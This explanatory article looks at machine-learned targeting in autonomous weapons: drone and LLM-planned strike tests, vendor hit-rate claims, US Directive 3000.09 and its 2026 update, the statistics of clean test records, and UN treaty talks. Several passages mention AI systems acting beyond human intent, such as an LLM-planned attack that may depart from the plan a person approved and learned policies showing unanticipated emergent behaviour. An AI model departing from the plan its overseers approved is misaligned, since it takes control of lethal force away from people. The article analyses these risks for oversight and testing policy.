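The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were trained to target fuel canisters and appear to have found them on their own. Their training most likely taught them what a canister looks like. People had already decided that every canister was worth attacking, and drones that recognised canisters better would have carried out that decision more reliably.

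### Language models that plan a strike

The American startup Scout AI has given learned software a larger part in the decision. TechSpot reports that in a closed test in California, a person entered a command and an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. That model assigned tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones, which located a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

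The system's decision-making is learned, but not in the same way as in the simulation experiments. General-purpose models of this size learn mainly from enormous amounts of text and other data, and TechSpot does not describe any training in simulated fights. The system may have no reward function for attacking, and so no penalty for hitting a civilian that anyone could look up. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, the system submits its plan for approval, so a person could still stop the mission beforehand. It then adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so the attack may differ from the plan the person approved.

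### What a 75% hit rate can mean

Shield AI's president, Ryan Tseng, told Aviation Week that munitions assisted by the company's Hivemind software strike their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). Shield AI sells the software, and the figure's meaning depends on what the company counts.

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions. Jamming and air defences stop 20 on the way. Of the 80 that arrive, 60 hit the intended target, 8 hit something else and 12 hit nothing. The following rates all describe these 100 launches.

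| What counts as a success | Out of all 100 launched | Out of the 80 that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the intended target | 60% | 75% |
| Hitting anything | 68% | 85% |

In this example, about 12% of the munitions that hit something hit the wrong thing, but none of the four rates measures this. If the 75% refers to intended targets, the other 25% could all have landed in empty fields or all have struck houses. The company's measure would be the same in both cases, despite the difference in harm to people living nearby. A buyer who wants to know how well the software chooses targets would have to ask separately how many wrong targets it hit.

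Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* reports a test in which five interceptors stopped five attacking drones. Fortem, the maker, said its software planned and coordinated every intercept without human involvement. If the intercepts are treated as independent, five successes out of five are still consistent with a failure rate of 45%, by the same calculation as for the fighter flights. The attacking drones also flew pre-programmed missions, so the test shows little about opponents that react.

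### Whether any weapon in service has learned to attack

Sorting the main cases by function shows the limits of the public evidence. A dash means the published accounts cited here identify nothing of that kind.

| Weapon | Learned | Hand-written | Software, method not stated | Decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish drone | Recognising vehicles | Ranking and pursuing them | – | Target types, priorities, map, start |
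| BAE's boat | – | – | Navigation, pursuit, aiming | Identifying the threat, authorising fire |
| Auterion's drones | – | – | Navigation, coordination, final approach | Objectives, authorising attacks |
| US Army drones | Recognition, in development in 2025 | – | Help with matching drones to targets | Target types, areas, ammunition |
| Ukrainian drones with final guidance | – | – | Final approach | Choosing the target |

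When makers explain how their software chooses actions, the method is often hand-written. Scientific Systems (2026) sells drone software whose mission manager uses behaviour trees, with priorities that operators set. A likely reason for this preference is that choosing among three types of vehicle is simple enough for a formula, which an officer can read and change before each mission. Learning would offer more in a fight with many weapons and an opponent who adapts. Limited computing power does not explain the preference, since a trained policy can choose within milliseconds.

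Recent purchases do not fill the gap. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Sweden bought a pair of drones in August 2026, one to find and track targets and the other to strike them, linked by software. In November, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reported that two German attack drones had passed live-fire trials. Such trials can show that a drone hits its target without showing who or what selected that target.

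Helsing trained its fighter agent Centaur by self-play to recommend when to shoot. That is not evidence that its HX-2 strike drone uses reinforcement learning to choose targets, though a learned attack decision would perhaps be less surprising from Helsing than from any other company. The HX-2 was already in use in Ukraine in 2025, according to ASDNews (2025).

Companies that sell openly have a reason to advertise an impressive capability, as Scaleout and Helsing did, so the lack of a known case is some evidence that they have not fielded such a system. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, including export rules, competitors and public hostility to autonomous weapons. For classified programmes, the lack of a known case is very weak evidence. Even announced systems can remain obscure. Singsit (2026), in *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*, reported in December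 on a drone system that its maker had shown at a closed event.

Watching the weapon also would not settle whether it ranks targets with a formula or a learned policy. Scaleout built its drone software from separate modules, so an engineer could in principle replace the ranking formula with a learned policy and leave the rest alone. The drone would look the same and might attack the same vehicle in every demonstration. An outsider could discover the change only from the maker's records or from a case where the two methods led to different targets.

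## US Directive 3000.09: what must be shown before such a weapon is used

The officials who approve American weapons can ask for a maker's records, which outsiders rarely see. Their main guide is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A learned engagement policy is therefore allowed if its developers can provide "sufficient confidence" that it will work as intended. The directive sets no numerical threshold for that confidence.

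### Human judgment, realistic tests and senior review

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who sets the area, the time and the types of target, as people did for the Swedish drone, might satisfy it.

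In a learned policy, some of that judgment comes from the designer who sets the penalty for a wrong attack in training. The directive does not mention reward functions, but it does require "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures". Reviewers could cite that requirement to request the reward function and a list of what the simulator contained.

Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes both the diving drone and the soldier who walked away from the goal. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

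Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. At the first review, they verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", including through its "target selection and engagement logic". Officials can read that logic if it is a hand-written formula, but for a learned policy they would have to see how it behaves in scenarios with civilians and ask whether its training included such scenarios.

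The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. One is an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at equipment, not people. A missile defence system like Patriot would normally fall into this group. Another is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense lists the "timing of when to fire" among the jobs software may do in such a weapon. As long as a person had picked the target, a policy like the one in BVR Sim, which learned when to shoot, could therefore time real shots without senior review, though the testing requirements would still apply.

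An operator may also select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definition leaves unclear whether the swarm may still hunt them one by one. A policy trained to attack tanks would probably hunt any tank it found, including ones that were never in the formation.

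The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no official statement denying it. The public therefore has no example of how much evidence reviewers consider sufficient.

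### When retraining changes the weapon

The directive mentions AI and "autonomy algorithms" but has no separate rules for machine learning, so its general rules on later changes apply. After the first operational tests, every change to a weapon needs appropriate further testing to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

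Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct faults. For a learned policy, this requirement conflicts with the requirement for testing. Developers may be able to retrain a policy overnight, but each correction produces an untested policy, and field trials take much longer.

Some of the extra testing depends on whether a change affects the weapon's "operating states" or the matrix that describes how it can move between them. This suits software with named modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking. Testers know what to examine when a programmer adds a mode, but retraining can change behaviour without adding one. In the earlier threshold example, a 20-point penalty for letting a combatant go lowered the firing threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. A machine retrained with that penalty would have the same modes and transitions, but it would attack people it had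 previously left alone.

The directive also does not settle whether a network with the same structure and new weights is a changed algorithm. To help decide, testers could run the old and new policies through the same 10,000 simulated situations and list every one in which they act differently. People can examine each difference if there are only five, but if there are 500, the earlier approval is a poor guide to the new policy.

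A weapon that kept learning in combat would change with every update. Read strictly, the directive would require testing it again after each one, which would in practice rule out learning during a mission.

The armed service that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. This requirement could have helped with Patriot in Iraq, where the weapon stayed the same but nearly everything in the air was friendly.

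### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is addressed to the "Secretary of War" because the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*).

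The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. It does not say which parts of the directive, if any, are such barriers. It also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, some of which may remain secret.

By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon appeared not to have published a revised directive. It could have issued one without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication and provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest that outsiders can check.

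Public descriptions of Directive 3000.09 are not always accurate. The directive sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further input from an operator, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's section on testing includes requirements for AI, although the same article states that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

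Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the update in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. He gave Hegseth until 26 June to answer. He had received no answers when NOTUS interviewed him the week after the letter.

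Congress may write parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting the directive. It would also require a way for operators to stop the weapon, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses.

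The register might help most with learned policies, because their rare faults may only show up in use. The record of "logic" would be harder to provide. A developer can save the policy's inputs, the network version and the score for each action, but these data do not show why the policy chose one target over another.

The Senate text still does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and lets it decide more of the details. In the summer of 2026, neither version was certain to become law.

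### What a clean test record can prove

The calculation for the fighter flights set the chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − q)ⁿ, to 5%, where q is the failure rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The last column of the table applies each rate to 1,000 attacks a day, roughly the pace at the start of the war with Iran.

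| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures this would mean at 1,000 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 every 20 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 1,000 days |

The real rate may be far lower than these limits. But Patriot's error rate over Iraq was about 0.005% per friendly sortie. To show that a new weapon was no worse, testers would need about 60,000 trials without an error, more than the number of flights the coalition made in 30 days of war.

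One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 trials in total to bring it back to 1%. If the developers retrain the policy to remove the fault, testers must, strictly speaking, restart the count from zero.

Picking the best of many candidates also weakens the evidence. If a company trains 100 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about five of them will get through 300 trials without a failure. The company could submit one of those five, although it is no better than the rest. Testers would need to run new trials of the chosen policy.

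The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team flies ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the policy fails. The team then has ten independent results, not 300, and a failure rate of 26% remains possible.

The greatest limitation is that a trial is evidence only about situations like the one tested. Let u be the share of real situations that resemble nothing in the tests. The policy might fail in all of them, so the limit becomes

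q ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 5%, 300 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of about 6%, and even an unlimited number could not rule out 5%. Once the team has run hundreds of trials, it would learn more by looking for situations it has missed than by repeating those it has already tested.

Simulation makes it easy to reach a very large n, and under the directive testers are to use it whenever feasible to check later changes. Three million simulated fights without a failure are strong evidence of how the weapon performs in the simulator, but u then includes everything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, such as civilians.

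The memorandum distinguishes reliability, which it defines as performing without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". Clean trials measure reliability, but to measure robustness, testers would have to try conditions that the designers did not plan for.

An enemy makes u harder to estimate because the enemy can choose the situation. If a policy fails only when a vehicle has a certain pattern on its roof, that pattern may never appear in testing, but an enemy who discovers it could put it on every vehicle. The directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, which addresses this problem only for tactics that testers can anticipate.

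The objects used in the trials also matter. A recogniser that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless objects could still have a 1% false-alarm rate, which in the Patriot example was enough to make most alarms false once hostile objects were rare. Three hundred trials without an error against enemy tanks would provide no evidence about false alarms.

### Skills and data

The directive assumes that the Pentagon has people who can design and judge such tests. But in a 2024 RAND study of reinforcement learning in command, Bunch and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon probably lacks specialists in the method and has difficulty keeping those it trains, because private employers pay well. They also warned that larger applications need more training data than the Pentagon may be able to supply.

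Researchers have published fixes for many of the individual problems with reinforcement learning, but Bunch and colleagues found none that solved all the problems a broad military application would probably have. They recommend that the Pentagon first establish what reinforcement learning adds to existing technology.

The study concerned software that advises commanders. The directive may not cover such software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A learned policy that only recommended targets would then need the same kind of evidence as one that fired at them.

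### Faster fielding or stricter tests

Supporters of faster fielding point out that rivals are not waiting. In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology changes too fast for militaries to keep up. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after its adoption.

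Faster testing can also make the results more relevant. Suppose a team can run 20 live trials a day and the enemy changes its jamming every two months. The team can finish 300 trials in 15 days, while the results still describe current conditions. Running 3,000 trials would take 150 days, and the enemy would have changed its jamming twice by then.

Another argument for speed is that the weapon already in use may be worse. If it hits the wrong target in 2% of attacks, 150 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a new weapon does better in similar conditions. Requiring a perfect record could even exclude a good weapon, since one with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 47% chance of passing that test. Testers can avoid this by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

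Gallego argues for stricter tests partly on strategic grounds. American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a host government could withdraw them after a single incident that killed civilians. An adversary might therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. A low average failure rate offers little protection, because the adversary needs only one situation in which the weapon fails.

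Running the same policy on many drones adds to the danger because they all share its faults. A soldier's misjudgment usually affects one engagement, but a thousand drones sent out together could make the same mistake many times before anyone notices the first one.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That trust is harder to share given the Pentagon's latest budget request, which, Liang reports, would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make that office responsible for checking autonomous weapons.

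Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field such weapons in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November requires the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The milestones Vincent lists include career fields, buying authority and the choice of a commander, but none concerns testing.

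The argument for speed is strongest for weapons with a narrow job, such as stopping missiles over open water, because testers can reproduce most of what the weapon will encounter. The directive already exempts many of these weapons from senior review. In a city, u is large and hard to estimate, so shortening the tests would remove evidence that the Pentagon could not easily replace. The Pentagon could instead save time on paperwork by requiring every developer to submit the reward function, a list of what the simulator contained and a count of trials by type of situation. Three officials could then review a weapon faster and with better information.

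### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty sets a standard of proof for weapons trained by machine learning, and states are still arguing about whether to negotiate one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the United Nations called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

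In September 2026, before the main meeting, three diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition made agreement on a preparatory document doubtful (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The expert group did adopt a report that month, but it was heavily weakened, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

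The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The member states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

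Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

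The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

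The reported wording of the new mandate doesn't mention machine learning or how predictable a weapon must be. A rule on predictability would face the same difficulty as "sufficient confidence" in the American directive, because states would have to agree on how often a weapon may behave in ways its users don't expect and under what conditions to test it. The expert group could take this up in 2027, but it too works by consensus.
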